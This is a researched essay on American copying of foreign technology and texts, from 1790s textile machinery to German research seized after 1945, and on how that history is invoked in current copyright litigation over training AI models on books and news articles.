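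The teams copied far more than anyone could use. FIAT calculated that covering just 67 plants would take about eleven years and require screening 3 billion pages and choosing 33 million of them. O'Reagan later wrote that the Americans did screen about 3 billion pages, but the dissertation gives that figure as a projection for work that officials considered impractical. A smaller American plan called for about 7.8 million frames of microfilm, and the teams had finished roughly half by late 1946.

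A company that ordered a roll might get a thousand pages in German with no index beyond the name of the industry. Orders could take more than a year to arrive. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, researchers went back to the captured files on making fuel from coal and found many of them untranslated and largely unused.

### Operation Paperclip

The U.S. military began recruiting German scientists in 1945 under Project Overcast, a secret effort to bring over the engineers who had built the V-2 rocket, including Wernher von Braun. After the name leaked, the military renamed the project Paperclip. It grew to include industrial specialists, and it also aimed to keep German scientists from working for other countries.

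Many Americans objected to hiring people who had worked for the Nazis. In January 1947 the Washington Post reported that the public disapproved by ten to seven. O'Reagan writes that the rocket scientists had at minimum been willing to work in facilities staffed by enslaved labourers, and that some of the physicians taken in had experimented on prisoners.

Recruiting people provided knowledge that microfilmed documents left out. Du Pont had hired Bayer's chemists after the First World War because the German patents omitted so much, and the investigators of 1945 had the same problem. O'Reagan cites a 1948 interview in which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer said that information travels best if you "wrap it up in a person". The French, who placed students in German laboratories and factories, got good results, while the Americans and British found their written reports relatively ineffective,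 according to an interview page on the work of O'Reagan (2021).

### What the ten-billion-dollar estimate counts

At a foreign ministers' meeting in Moscow in 1947, Vyacheslav Molotov of the Soviet Union accused the United States and Britain of together taking about $10 billion in reparations in the form of German patents and technical knowledge. George Marshall, the American secretary of state, angrily denied it. The historian John Gimbel accepted that any exact number would be speculative but concluded that Molotov's was "probably not far from the mark".

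Most valuations of the knowledge taken from Germany measured what it had cost the Germans or what it might be worth on the market. Some added the market value of copied patents and blueprints to the cost of the research behind them. Others relied on companies' statements of how much research they had been spared. FIAT's final report of July 1947 counted a "reasonable percentage" of German research spending and arrived at billions of dollars, perhaps a thousand times what the project had cost. The Office of Alien Property Custodian said that it could not assign a value to its own wartime seizures, which included 41,000 patents and patent applications.

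O'Reagan offers no alternative total and argues that counting this way is a mistake, because knowledge should count only if someone understood it and used it. Suppose a German firm spent a million marks developing a process, and an American team microfilmed the results. If nobody in America read the film, American industry gained nothing, and the German firm did not necessarily lose any money.

Much of what the teams copied fails that test, partly because German technology was often no better than what Americans already had. The trade journal American Machinist complained that "not one in ten" FIAT reports contained useful data. A British office that processed the documents thought perhaps 5 percent were of real value to industry. Nobody disputes the importance of German work on aircraft and rockets, and investigators were also more impressed by German chemicals. But Du Pont reported few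 direct gains, though it said it had obtained basic ideas to develop. Another company told officials that seeing a German process had given it the confidence to develop a quite different one.

Another objection to the $10 billion figure is that a valuable process could be hard to learn from documents. That objection would hold even if German technology had been ahead in every field.

American firms that reported disappointment had reasons to play down what they learned, including pride and a wish to keep competitors away. One chemical manufacturer suspected that others had avoided investigating a German process because it threatened their own secret processes. O'Reagan thinks such motives mattered little, because so many firms and journals complained. The agencies, meanwhile, needed large numbers to justify their budgets.

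Gimbel's figure is therefore best read as a rough value for the research that the Germans had to open to inspection. It is probably much too high as a measure of what American industry gained. The gain could still have been large in a few fields, but nobody has a reliable way to measure the total.

### Copying from a defeated country

In the 1940s the US government suspended copyrights that American law had granted and sent investigators into German factories whose owners could not turn them away. Germany had no government of its own to object. A copier without this access would have had to wait for a German company to publish or sell something, or bribe one of its employees. In earlier cases, Samuel Slater had broken British law at his own risk, and the publishers who reprinted Dickens had used books that American law had never protected.

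Taking German books and research also had a justification that ordinary copying lacks, since Germany had started the war and owed reparations for the damage. But the Americans never put a value on what they took. General Lucius Clay, who ran the American occupation, tried to have the knowledge credited to Germany's reparations account but failed. He had the investigations shut down to help the German economy recover, and the American teams stopped work in June 1947.

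Gimbel believed that the programme slowed the revival of German research and industry. O'Reagan points out that West Germany was an economic and scientific power again within a decade, and that the long contact between investigators and German firms led to business that benefited both sides. The firms may still have lost something, since they might have done even better if they had kept their secrets.

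The United States was also no longer trying to catch up. By the 1940s it led Germany by a wide margin in output per person, and investigators of the German aircraft industry found lathes copied from an American design. O'Reagan thinks Germany's old reputation explains much of the effort, because officials had the same power over Japanese industry but decided that a large search there would not be worth the cost.

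## How much of American industrial growth copying explains

The United States was already ahead of Germany by the 1940s, so the German technology it took then is poor evidence of how it first industrialised.

| Case | What Americans took | Lawful in the United States? | Who lost | Who got paid | Evidence that Americans gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machinery, 1789–1815 | British machines and know-how | Yes, though often against British law | British yarn and cloth exporters; hardly any patent holders | The workers who brought the know-how | Clear that mills used it; weak on how much growth it caused |
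| Foreign inventions, 1793–1861 | Any invention without an American patent | Yes | Foreign inventors whom the law excluded or overcharged | Few, as far as anyone knows | Weak |
| British books, 1790–1891 | Texts | Yes | British authors, and perhaps American ones | Some authors, through trade courtesy | Good for readers, mixed for American writers |
| German chemical patents, First World War | Patent rights | Yes, under a wartime statute | German firms | The Chemical Foundation, but not the former owners | Fairly strong for invention in the licensed fields |
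| German science books, Second World War | Copyrights | Yes, under wartime powers | German publishers and authors | The government, on the owners' behalf | Fairly strong for citations |
| German factory research, 1944–47 | Records and processes | Yes, on the government's authority | German firms, to a disputed extent | Nobody | Weak outside a few fields |

The best evidence comes from the wartime patents and books, because economists could compare those the government licensed with similar ones it did not. But people who say America grew by copying usually mean the spinning mills of the 1790s, for which nobody has a comparable measurement.

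### Growth with foreign rights respected

How fast the economy would have grown if Americans had respected foreign rights depends on which rights one means.

Honouring every British patent would have made little difference to the early American cotton mills, because Arkwright had already lost his patents in England. The Waltham company might have owed Horrocks a fee for his dressing machine. Obeying Britain's bans on emigration and machine exports would have held American mills back much more. A mill owner would have had to design his own machines or wait decades for Parliament to relax the rules. These bans were trade restrictions that a patent treaty would not have enforced, so the copying that mattered most probably had little to do with intellectual property.

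Even the length of the delay is uncertain. Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Industrial Revolution in the United States*, notes that most new British technologies were in use somewhere overseas within ten years, despite the bans. In his view, getting the information was often easier than putting it to use. American ironmasters knew that the British smelted iron with coke, a fuel made from coal, and were free to do the same, but they went on using charcoal into the 1830s because they lacked cheap coal of the right kind. Pennsylvania's anthracite, a hard coal, was little use to them until the early 1840s, when a local company recruited a Welsh ironmaker, David Thomas, to introduce a new hot-blast method.

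Economists can at least split national growth into broad sources:

growth in output per person = growth in hours worked per person + α × growth in capital per hour + residual

Here α is the weight of capital in production. The residual, known as total factor productivity, is the growth left over after counting extra work and extra capital. It includes new technology along with everything else that nobody measured. Rosenbloom reports these estimates by the economists Moses Abramovitz and Paul David, in percent a year:

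| Period | Growth in output per person | From more hours | From more capital | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1855 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 1855–1890 | 1.47 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

Attributing the entire residual before 1855 to copied foreign technology is generous, but even then copying would have raised income per person by about 12 percent over 55 years, at 0.20 percent a year. Actual income per person rose by about 60 percent.

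Copying could account for more than that 12 percent, because a copied machine can also attract investment, and the formula counts a new mill as capital. But the residual also includes gains from American inventions and better-run workshops, which have nothing to do with copying. And if Americans had respected foreign rights, they would still have obtained most of these technologies by paying a fee or waiting some years.

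### Why results for single industries do not add up

The studies in earlier sections measured patents, citations and book prices. There is no agreed way to convert an extra citation to a chemistry handbook into dollars of national income. Most of the studies compared one group with another, so they can't detect a gain that both groups shared, and they may count a shift of effort from one group to the other as a gain.

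The trade disruptions of 1807 to 1815 show how large such a shift can be. President Jefferson's embargo, later trade bans and the War of 1812 kept most British manufactures out of the country. In a working paper, *Trade Disruptions and America's Early Industrialization* (2024), Joseph Davis and Douglas Irwin used output data for 27 industries to estimate the effects. Between 1811 and 1814, production nearly tripled in "infant" industries that competed with imports, such as cotton textiles. It fell by almost 70 percent in industries that depended on trade, such as shipbuilding. Total industrial output grew no faster than before, so the growth in cotton alone would overstate how much the war industrialised America.

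In the 1820s, infant industries still produced 20 to 40 percent more than their earlier trend predicted, and trade-dependent industries produced 20 to 40 percent less. In the published article, Davis and Irwin (2026) more cautiously describe the shift as lasting "at least temporarily".

Cotton was also a small part of the economy. Manufacturing employed just over 3 percent of American workers in 1810 and 19 percent in 1870. Cotton goods were the largest manufacturing industry in 1860 but accounted for only 6.4 percent of manufacturing value added. These shares understate cotton's influence by an unknown amount, because mechanics who had learned to build textile machines went on to build locomotives and other machinery.

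National estimates vary widely even for railways, where the data are much better. Economists can compare counties before and after the track arrived, but this only shows how counties did relative to one another, so they need a model of the whole economy to get a national figure. Researchers in a project described by the National Bureau of Economic Research estimated that American productivity in 1890 would have been 28 percent lower without railways. Earlier estimates had put the loss at roughly 3 percent of GDP. The new figure is much higher because the model allows for labour and capital being in the wrong places to begin with. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, also found much larger gains than earlier studies for this reason. No comparable study exists for copying, and one would be harder to do because there is no equivalent of a railway map to show who copied what.

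### Protection from imports

Ten years after Slater's mill first spun cotton, Americans had the technology but hardly any cotton industry. Rosenbloom reports that the United States had about 2,000 cotton spindles in 1800, compared with 3.3 million in Britain. In 1807 the cloth from New England's mills was worth only about 8 percent as much as the cloth imported from Britain.

The embargo then blocked imports of British cloth and exports of American raw cotton. Between 1807 and 1814 the price of cloth nearly doubled relative to cotton, and investors rushed to open mills. The country had 96,000 spindles by 1810 and 1.1 million by 1830. Rosenbloom thinks Lowell and his partners would probably not have founded the Waltham company without this accident, and that the company would probably have failed after the war without the tariff Lowell helped to obtain in 1816.

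Protection alone was not enough either. Philadelphia's textile makers also boomed during the war, but they invested little in power looms. Davis and Irwin report that textile employment there fell from 3,500 in 1816 to 400 in 1819. The New England mills adopted the power loom and survived the return of British imports.

If the mills needed both the loom and protection, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of their success each one explains. Taking away either would have removed the whole gain, so each would account for 100 percent of it and the two shares would add up to 200 percent. Any estimate of how much American growth came from copying has the same problem.

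Historians disagree about how long the American cotton industry needed its tariff. Frank Taussig thought it could have managed without the tariff by the early 1830s. Mark Bils and Knick Harley argued that it needed protection until at least the 1850s. Rosenbloom adds that American cloth was largely uncompetitive in Canada, where the American tariff gave it no help. Irwin and Peter Temin replied that American and British mills made different kinds of cloth and did not compete directly.

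Davis and Irwin estimate in *The Antebellum U.S. Iron Industry* that the tariff raised iron output by 30 to 40 percent, although changes in import prices mattered more. But Klein and Meissner (2024) found in *Did Tariffs Make American Manufacturing Great?* that tariffs between 1870 and 1909 lowered output per worker. The tariffs also raised prices, total output and employment, apparently because they let smaller and less productive firms into the market.

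### Resources, markets and people

Natural resources mattered most late in the century. Wright (1990), in *The Origins of American Industrial Success, 1879-1940*, found that American manufactured exports relied unusually heavily on minerals and other nonrenewable resources, and that this reliance grew between 1880 and 1920. David and Wright (1996), in *The Origins of American Resource Abundance*, argue that Americans exploited their deposits far more thoroughly than other countries did, so geological luck was only part of the reason.

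The clearest example is the Mesabi range in Minnesota, whose iron ore halved domestic ore prices in the mid-1890s. Irwin (2003) estimates that this lowered the export prices of iron and steel as much as a decade of the industry's productivity growth did. Allen (2013) doubts that resources favoured American manufacturers in general, partly because trade evened out prices between Britain and the United States. That argument works for goods that merchants could ship cheaply, such as raw cotton, but is weaker for Mesabi ore, which Irwin says the country did not export.

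The large internal market also encouraged invention. Sokoloff found that patenting rose as canals and other transport reached new districts, most sharply near the Erie Canal in the 1820s. In his 2004 review of Chang's book *Kicking Away the Ladder*, Irwin adds high literacy, secure property and widespread land ownership to the early advantages. He also cites Stephen Broadberry's finding that the United States overtook Britain in income per person largely by raising productivity in services, not in manufacturing. If that is right, copied machinery leaves much of America's lead over Britain unexplained.

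The effect of schooling is harder to judge. Almost half of Khan and Sokoloff's "great inventors" had at most a few years of schooling, so advanced technical education explains little of early American invention. But general literacy may have helped, since a mechanic who could read could learn from printed descriptions.

Immigration overlaps with copying, because people like Slater brought technology with them. Sequeira, Nunn and Qian (2018), in *Immigrants and the Making of America*, studied European immigration between 1850 and 1920. Immigrants tended to settle where the railway had recently arrived, so counties that got a railway during a surge of immigration received more of them. Those counties industrialised more and produced more inventions. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they estimate that income per person today is about 20 percent higher in a county with a middling amount of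 past immigration than in one with none. They acknowledge that some of this prosperity may have moved from other counties, so the national gain could be smaller.

Americans also developed much of the technology themselves. Oliver Evans of Delaware developed a high-pressure steam engine at about the same time as Richard Trevithick in Britain. It burned more fuel than James Watt's engine but was smaller and cheaper to build, which suited a country with plenty of firewood and little capital. Mechanics in government armories developed ways of making guns with special-purpose machines. British industrialists came to study these methods in 1853, and a committee of Parliament then recommended building an armory on the American model, with American machinery.

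Manufacturers also improved trades that relied little on imported machines. Sokoloff estimated that total factor productivity in northeastern manufacturing grew by 1.8 to 2.2 percent a year between 1820 and 1860, including 2.0 to 2.1 percent in furniture and woodworking but only 1.4 to 1.7 percent in cotton textiles. He attributed most of the progress to better organisation and small changes to existing equipment.

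Copying probably affected when certain industries began more than how fast the whole economy grew. Income per person rose by only about 0.6 percent a year between 1790 and 1830, when Americans depended most on British textile technology. It rose by almost 2.2 percent a year between 1870 and 1890, when they relied much more on their own. Early copying may have had delayed effects, but by the later period it was one of many causes of growth.

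### Chang's ladder

Chang's best-known version of the argument is *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), an article and a book that take their title from a phrase by the nineteenth-century economist Friedrich List. Chang argues that rich countries protected their industries and took foreign technology while they were developing, and now tell poor countries to do neither. In his 2001 paper, he points out that American policy in the late nineteenth century was inconsistent, because the United States pressed other countries to improve their patent laws while it still refused copyright to foreign authors.

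Irwin accepts much of this history but not the economic conclusion. He objects that Chang infers cause from timing, and that America might have grown in spite of its policies. He also says that Chang studied only countries that succeeded, which is like studying smoking only among people who lived to be very old.

Irwin was writing mainly about tariffs, but his point about selection applies at least as well to copying. Most of the world was as free as Massachusetts to build Arkwright's machines, yet few countries industrialised in the first half of the nineteenth century. Freedom to copy was therefore far from sufficient, though it may still have been necessary for countries that started late. This does not resolve Chang's complaint about fairness.

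Khan and Sokoloff emphasise domestic patents, which they say drew ordinary people into invention because they were cheap and secure. By 1810 Americans were patenting more per person than the British. Chang gives these counts little weight because many early patents covered devices already in use. That is a fair objection to counts from before 1836, but it does not explain why patents more than quadrupled in the 1850s, when examiners were checking applications.

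Khan argues that a country's intellectual property laws follow its level of development. If so, countries may have strong or weak laws because of how rich they are, and neither side can use a comparison of countries at one moment to show whether the laws affected their wealth.

### Patents and the direction of invention

World's fairs make it possible to study innovation in countries that had no patents to count. Moser (2003), in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, used the catalogues of the Crystal Palace exhibition of 1851 and the Centennial Exhibition in Philadelphia in 1876. Committees chose the exhibits for novelty and usefulness, whether or not they were patented. Her main comparison covers about 18,000 exhibits from northern Europe, including some from Switzerland and Denmark in 1851 and from Switzerland and the Netherlands in 1876, when these countries had no patents or almost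 none.

Moser found no evidence that patent laws increased the amount of innovation. Switzerland, which had no patent law, had the second-highest number of exhibits per person at the 1851 world's fair in London. But countries without patent laws concentrated on different industries. A quarter of their exhibits in 1851 were scientific instruments, compared with at most a seventh elsewhere, and they showed less machinery. After the Netherlands abolished patents in 1869, food processing rose from 11 to 37 percent of Dutch exhibits.

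Her explanation is that inventors choose between patents and secrecy. A food recipe might have a 5 percent chance of being discovered each year, so it would stay secret for 20 years on average, longer than a 14-year patent would last. A machine that competitors can take apart might have a 50 percent chance, so it would stay secret for only two years on average. Without patents, the recipe's inventor would lose nothing, but the machine's inventor would lose about twelve years of protection. People would then put more effort into recipes and less into machines.

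The Dutch change is the best evidence for this, because politicians abolished the patent law for reasons unrelated to food. The Swiss figures are less convincing, since Switzerland could have specialised in instruments for other reasons. So few countries lacked patent laws that one unusual case can strongly affect the result.

Later work supports the idea that secrecy mattered. Moser (2012) found that 89 percent of British exhibits in 1851 were unpatented, and that inventors used patents most where competitors could easily work out how a product was made. The effect of patent laws on the total amount of innovation is less settled. Donges and Selgert (2021) found that German states sent more exhibits to world's fairs after adopting Prussia's patent law. They attribute this to more competition and a freer spread of knowledge, so the result does not suggest that stronger patents always produce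 more inventions.

Moser's comparison left out the United States, which would have been hard to classify. Before 1836 American machine builders could patent their own improvements and use European machines for free. Swiss inventors could also use foreign technology for free, but they had no patents at home. If Moser is right about machinery, the American rules should have favoured machine building, but her study does not test this.

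### What a country may still copy

Copying a machine already in use can discourage only later inventions, and only if inventors had hoped to earn money in the copying country. Chang argues that poor countries' markets are usually too small to affect what foreign companies research. This is plausible for one small country but less so for a large one, or for many small ones copying at once. A small market can also become large. The American population rose more than fifteenfold in the century after 1790, so free reprinting cost British authors far more in Dickens's time than when Congress first allowed it.

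The need for patents also varies by industry. Chang cites a 1986 survey in which Edwin Mansfield asked research executives at 100 American firms what share of their recent inventions they would not have developed without patents. The share was 60 percent in pharmaceuticals, 38 percent in other chemicals, and zero in textiles and motor vehicles. Executives had some reason to exaggerate their dependence on patents, but the differences between industries are large. These differences fit Khan's suggestion of exempting particular industries better than they fit a general policy of weak patents.

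TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1995 agreement on intellectual property, now limits how far a country can follow the American example. According to Chang, it requires national treatment and patents lasting at least 20 years. It restricts compulsory licences, which cannot be exclusive. In disputes over patented processes, the accused firm may have to prove that it used a different method. Countries can still refuse to patent medical treatments, plants and animals. Developing countries had until 2000 to comply and the poorest had until 2006, though members have since extended the 2006 deadline. A country that breaks the rules risks trade sanctions.

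Irwin argues that Chang exaggerates how far trade agreements stop poor countries from protecting their industries. Irwin may be right about tariffs, but the agreements would now forbid early American patent law. The citizens-only rule of 1793 and the $500 fee for British inventors would both violate national treatment, and the fourteen-year patent term would be too short.

Chang wants poor countries to have shorter patents, easier compulsory licences and lower royalties. He also says that they most need the practical skill of adapting foreign technology to local conditions, which nobody can patent. This rather weakens his case against patents, because removing them would not supply that skill. He replies that people acquire it by imitating products and making small changes to them, and that TRIPS restricts this kind of learning.

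Under TRIPS, a patent still applies only where it was granted. A factory in a poor country can build a machine if the inventor never patented it there or the patent has expired. It can also hire a foreigner who knows how to run the machine, as Moses Brown did, although trade-secret law may limit what that person can bring from a former employer.

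## The American precedent in the dispute over AI training data

The largest American dispute over unlicensed use is now about AI developers training language models on books, news articles and web pages, usually without asking the owners. Walled Culture's *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI's training of LLMs* (2026) counts nearly 200 lawsuits against AI companies, most of them over copyright. Some supporters of the AI companies say the country has always gained by letting people build on existing work, while rights holders say it gained by protecting that work.

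### How training copies works

A developer first collects text, for example by downloading web pages or scanning books, and stores it. During training, the developer makes more copies, splits the text into words or parts of words, and turns these into numbers. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and a program compares the prediction with the real word and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. After very many repetitions, the model can write new text by making one prediction after another. It can sometimes reproduce passages from the works it was trained on, though it does not store them as readable text.

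A developer that copies a protected book needs permission or a legal exception. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which supports OpenAI, treats collecting the works, training on them, and producing outputs separately, because each stage may raise different legal questions. A company could train lawfully and still infringe if its chatbot reproduced a whole article.

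AI companies have also argued that they use only the parts of a work that copyright does not protect, such as facts and patterns of language. Two federal judges rejected this argument in 2025. One of them noted that Anthropic had chosen books partly because they contained "rich protectible expression".

The companies therefore rely mainly on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges developed it and Congress wrote it into the 1976 Copyright Act. Courts decide each case by weighing four factors:

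1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose.
2. The nature of the copied work. Courts protect fiction more strongly than factual writing.
3. How much of the work the copier used.
4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value.

An unlicensed reprint of a Dickens novel would do badly on all four fair use factors because it served the same purpose as the original, copied a work of fiction, took all of it, and competed with the London edition. American publishers didn't need a fair use defence because Dickens had no American copyright, but AI developers do need one because most of the authors they copy have valid rights.

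### What the courts have decided

| Case | Decision | What the developer used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Trial court, June 2025 | Books | Fair for training on lawfully acquired copies; not for a library of pirated ones |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Trial court, June 2025 | Books | Fair, on the evidence these authors offered |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Appeals court, September 2026 | Summaries of legal points | Not fair |

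In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup compared training to a reader learning from books and called it "exceedingly transformative". But Anthropic had also allegedly downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and Alsup held that wanting them for training did not excuse those copies. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) praised the ruling as "somewhat nuanced".

Anthropic settled the claims over the downloaded books for $1.5 billion, and a federal judge gave final approval in July 2026. According to Shimel (2026), in *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?*, this is the largest known US copyright settlement and covers roughly 500,000 titles. That is about $3,000 a title before legal costs. The settlement left Alsup's ruling on lawfully acquired books in place, so it does not show that developers must pay for training itself.

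Meta won *Kadrey* because the authors suing it presented too little evidence of harm. Judge Vince Chhabria warned that other authors might win with better evidence that AI-written books were flooding the market and reducing sales of books written by people. This theory, known as market dilution, goes further than the usual claim of market harm, because a new romance novel can draw readers away from an older one without copying a sentence of it.

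The Ross case is the first in which a federal appeals court ruled on AI training. The start-up Ross Intelligence wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions. The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. The trial judge found that the copying of 2,243 headnotes was so close that no reasonable juror could deny it.

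Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the appeals court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw. Its system returned passages from existing opinions and wrote nothing new.

*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) argues the rights holders' side. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the headnotes should not have had copyright, under the rule that nobody can own the wording of an idea expressible in only a few ways. The ruling most threatens a company that trains on a competitor's product in order to replace it. Its implications for a general chatbot are less clear,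 and it does not bind courts in New York, where the most important case is pending.

That case combines about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including ones by the Authors Guild and The New York Times. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November and had not ruled by mid-November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The news publishers alone claim rights in 10.8 million works.

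### The government's change of emphasis

In a May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office said that fair use depended on which works were used, where the copies came from, what the model was for, and how the developer controlled its outputs. The office warned that companies might go beyond fair use if they trained on vast collections of expressive work to produce commercial content that competed in the same markets, especially if they used illegal copies. The day after the report came out, the administration told Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office, that it was removing her. The motive is disputed, and the courts have let her stay in the job while her lawsuit continues.

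In its National Policy Framework of March 2026, the White House took the firmer view that training on copyrighted material did not violate copyright law, but it acknowledged the disagreement and wanted the courts to settle it. It suggested that Congress consider ways for rights holders to license their works collectively, without deciding when a licence was required.

On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department asked Stein to hold that training is fair use. It called such use "transformative—spectacularly so", a phrase taken from Alsup. It argued that only the largest technology companies could afford licences and that the fees would mostly subsidise big media companies. The department treated outputs separately and accepted that some could infringe. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) also quotes the department's view that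 Chhabria's reasoning on market harm was "deeply flawed".

The filing does not bind the judge. It surprised both the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, according to *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026). The law professor Matthew Sag thought the Justice Department had mostly got the law right, and he approved of keeping training separate from outputs (*DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, 2026).

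### The claim that America prospered through free use

The broadest historical argument is that Americans became rich by using other people's work freely and should let AI companies do the same. Techdirt's 2013 article on the Industrial Revolution used the first half of this argument to oppose stronger patents and copyrights. Peter Baldwin wrote about the founders in a similar spirit. Both works appeared years before ChatGPT, so neither was a defense of AI training.

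OpenAI has appealed to more recent history. In October 2026 it published excerpts from 20 supporting briefs and accused the Times of asking people to ignore "a half century of legal history and progress" (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Congress had codified fair use half a century earlier, in 1976. The successes people usually cite from the period since then are the video recorder, which the Supreme Court protected in 1984, and Google's searchable database of scanned books, which an appeals court approved in 2015.

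Other supporters cite older precedents, but from legal doctrine rather than industrial copying. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that the market dilution theory would abandon "300-year-old copyright principles". The Department of Justice quotes an English judge's 1802 warning that "one must not put manacles upon science", though in the same sentence the judge promised to protect every man's copyright.

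The department also cites *Folsom v. Marsh* (1841), the case in which American fair use began. Justice Joseph Story found that a short life of George Washington infringed copyright by reusing more than 300 pages from a longer edition of Washington's papers. An American editor could therefore stop unlicensed copying at a time when Dickens could not, which counts against treating the whole period as one of free use.

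These legal precedents are more relevant to Stein's decision than the reprint trade, because he has to decide a question of fair use. But they support a narrower historical claim, that American law has long allowed some copying for new purposes. They don't show whether the country became richer as a result.

### Hollywood and Edison's patents

A popular variation uses early films instead of British books. In this version, film-makers moved to California to escape Thomas Edison's patents, and so founded Hollywood on unlicensed use. Lessig used the story in his 2004 book *Free Culture* to argue that the film industry had begun by doing what it now condemned.

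In 1908 Edison's company and several competitors pooled their patents on cameras, projectors and film in a new firm, the Motion Picture Patents Company. Independent producers often worked without its licences, and it sued many of them. Moving from New York to Los Angeles could make a producer harder to catch, but using an unlicensed camera was still illegal there, because these were American patents, unlike the British ones that Francis Cabot Lowell's company could ignore.

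Escaping Edison was also only part of the reason filmmakers moved to California. Selig and Biograph, which belonged to Edison's group and had no need to hide from it, were filming in Los Angeles by 1910. California offered sunshine and varied scenery all year. The independents did benefit from court rulings against the Patents Company. A federal court found in 1915 that the company had broken antitrust law, and the Supreme Court held in 1917 that it could not use a projector patent to control which films people showed.

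The story therefore fits an argument about dominant patent owners who try to control a whole industry. It has little bearing on copyright or foreign technology. The closest equivalent in AI would be a company that infringed valid American rights and hoped the courts would later limit them.

### Rivalry with China

The argument that has most influenced policy barely relies on nineteenth-century history. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to preserve American models' ability to learn from copyrighted material and linked this to competition with China. The Justice Department later argued similarly that strict rules would give an advantage to "foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered", and listed military uses of AI such as analysing intelligence and recommending targets. Shimel traces the steps from OpenAI's proposal to the government's filing but concedes that the sequence does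 not prove that OpenAI dictated the filing.

In *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, law professor Edward Lee argues that developing new AI is itself a transformative purpose under the first fair use factor, and mentions its importance for the country's "economic standing in the world". He relies on the history of AI research at universities, where researchers trained models on large collections of copyrighted work before companies did so commercially. That history supports the claim that training serves research, but it is weaker support for a company selling the result, since the first factor also covers whether a use is commercial.

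In a comparison with the earlier history, the United States is now in Britain's position, because it leads in AI and fears being copied or overtaken. While American publishers were reprinting British books, Britain lengthened its own authors' copyright in 1814 and banned imports of foreign reprints. The rivalry argument supports weakening authors' rights in the leading country, which is different from what Britain did, though this doesn't prove that Britain chose well.

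The First World War is a closer match for the security argument, because dye-making mattered then partly because of explosives. But Congress passed a statute to allow compulsory licences, and American firms paid royalties. The Justice Department now wants a court to find that AI companies owe nothing under existing law. Shimel, who runs a publishing company and says it has never received a dollar for AI training, objects that Congress has not added competition with China "as a fifth fair-use factor". He writes that if the country needs his property, it can pay for it.

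No one knows how much licensing would slow American developers. The Justice Department says that licensing would put them at a disadvantage but takes no position on whether it is feasible. Chhabria called Meta's claim that a ruling against it would stop the technology "ridiculous". He pointed to forecasts that Meta's AI products would earn $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over ten years. Such revenue could cover large payments to authors. The department's strongest point about competition is that a start-up without it might have to leave the market.

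### Copyright when it was shorter and narrower

Wayne Brough of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, begins his essay *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (3 December 2026) with the first copyright act. He contrasts its "original 14-year term", which renewal could extend to 28 years, with the present term of the author's life plus 70 years. He mainly opposes the market dilution theory, arguing that fair use has let copyright adapt to new technology and that competition is not infringement.

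The short copyright term of 1790 is a good argument for letting developers use old books, but a weaker one in a case about recent work. The Times's articles from 2020 would still be protected by the 1790 rule, provided that the newspaper had registered them. A shorter term would leave open whether training on newer work is fair use.

Copyright in 1790 also covered fewer uses. It protected maps, charts and books against unauthorised printing and sale. As late as 1853, a federal court held that a German translation of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* did not infringe Harriet Beecher Stowe's copyright. A lawyer then might well have thought that using a novel to train a machine to write something different did not infringe copyright either. But developers also make complete copies of the novel in the process, and it is hard to guess how a court of the 1850s would have treated copies that nobody read or sold.

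Lessig is more concerned with who has to obey copyright than with how long it lasts. He objects that a law meant to make commercial companies pay creators came to cover ordinary people too. OpenAI and Meta are commercial companies, so this history does not obviously favour exempting them.

### Copiers who object to being copied

Critics of the AI companies use history differently, to accuse them of hypocrisy. Comparing two bills before Congress, Shimel writes, "Apparently, intellectual property becomes strategically important after it enters the model." The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether a developer had trained on their work. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the government help developers stop foreign competitors from extracting their models' abilities, for instance by distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

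The precedents include Pennsylvania and Samuel Slater's firm, which both tried to keep others from getting textile technology that had come from England. Some rights holders also have a history of copying. The Association of American Publishers, which filed a brief against OpenAI, counts HarperCollins as a member. HarperCollins is the successor to Harper and Brothers, which reprinted Dickens.

These comparisons show that firms and governments tend to favour free copying until they have something worth copying. They don't settle who is right in the current dispute. A developer could be wrong to train on authors' books without permission but right to object when foreign competitors train on its model's outputs, or the reverse, because the two practices raise different legal questions. Harper's copying in the 1850s also doesn't reduce the rights of a novelist it publishes today.

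People's views on older disputes over copying also don't reliably predict their views on AI. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, a long-standing critic of strict patent rules for poor countries, joined a brief for the plaintiffs. Christopher Sprigman, who had disputed Steven Tepp's claims for the 1891 act, joined a brief supporting neither side.

### The rights holders' history

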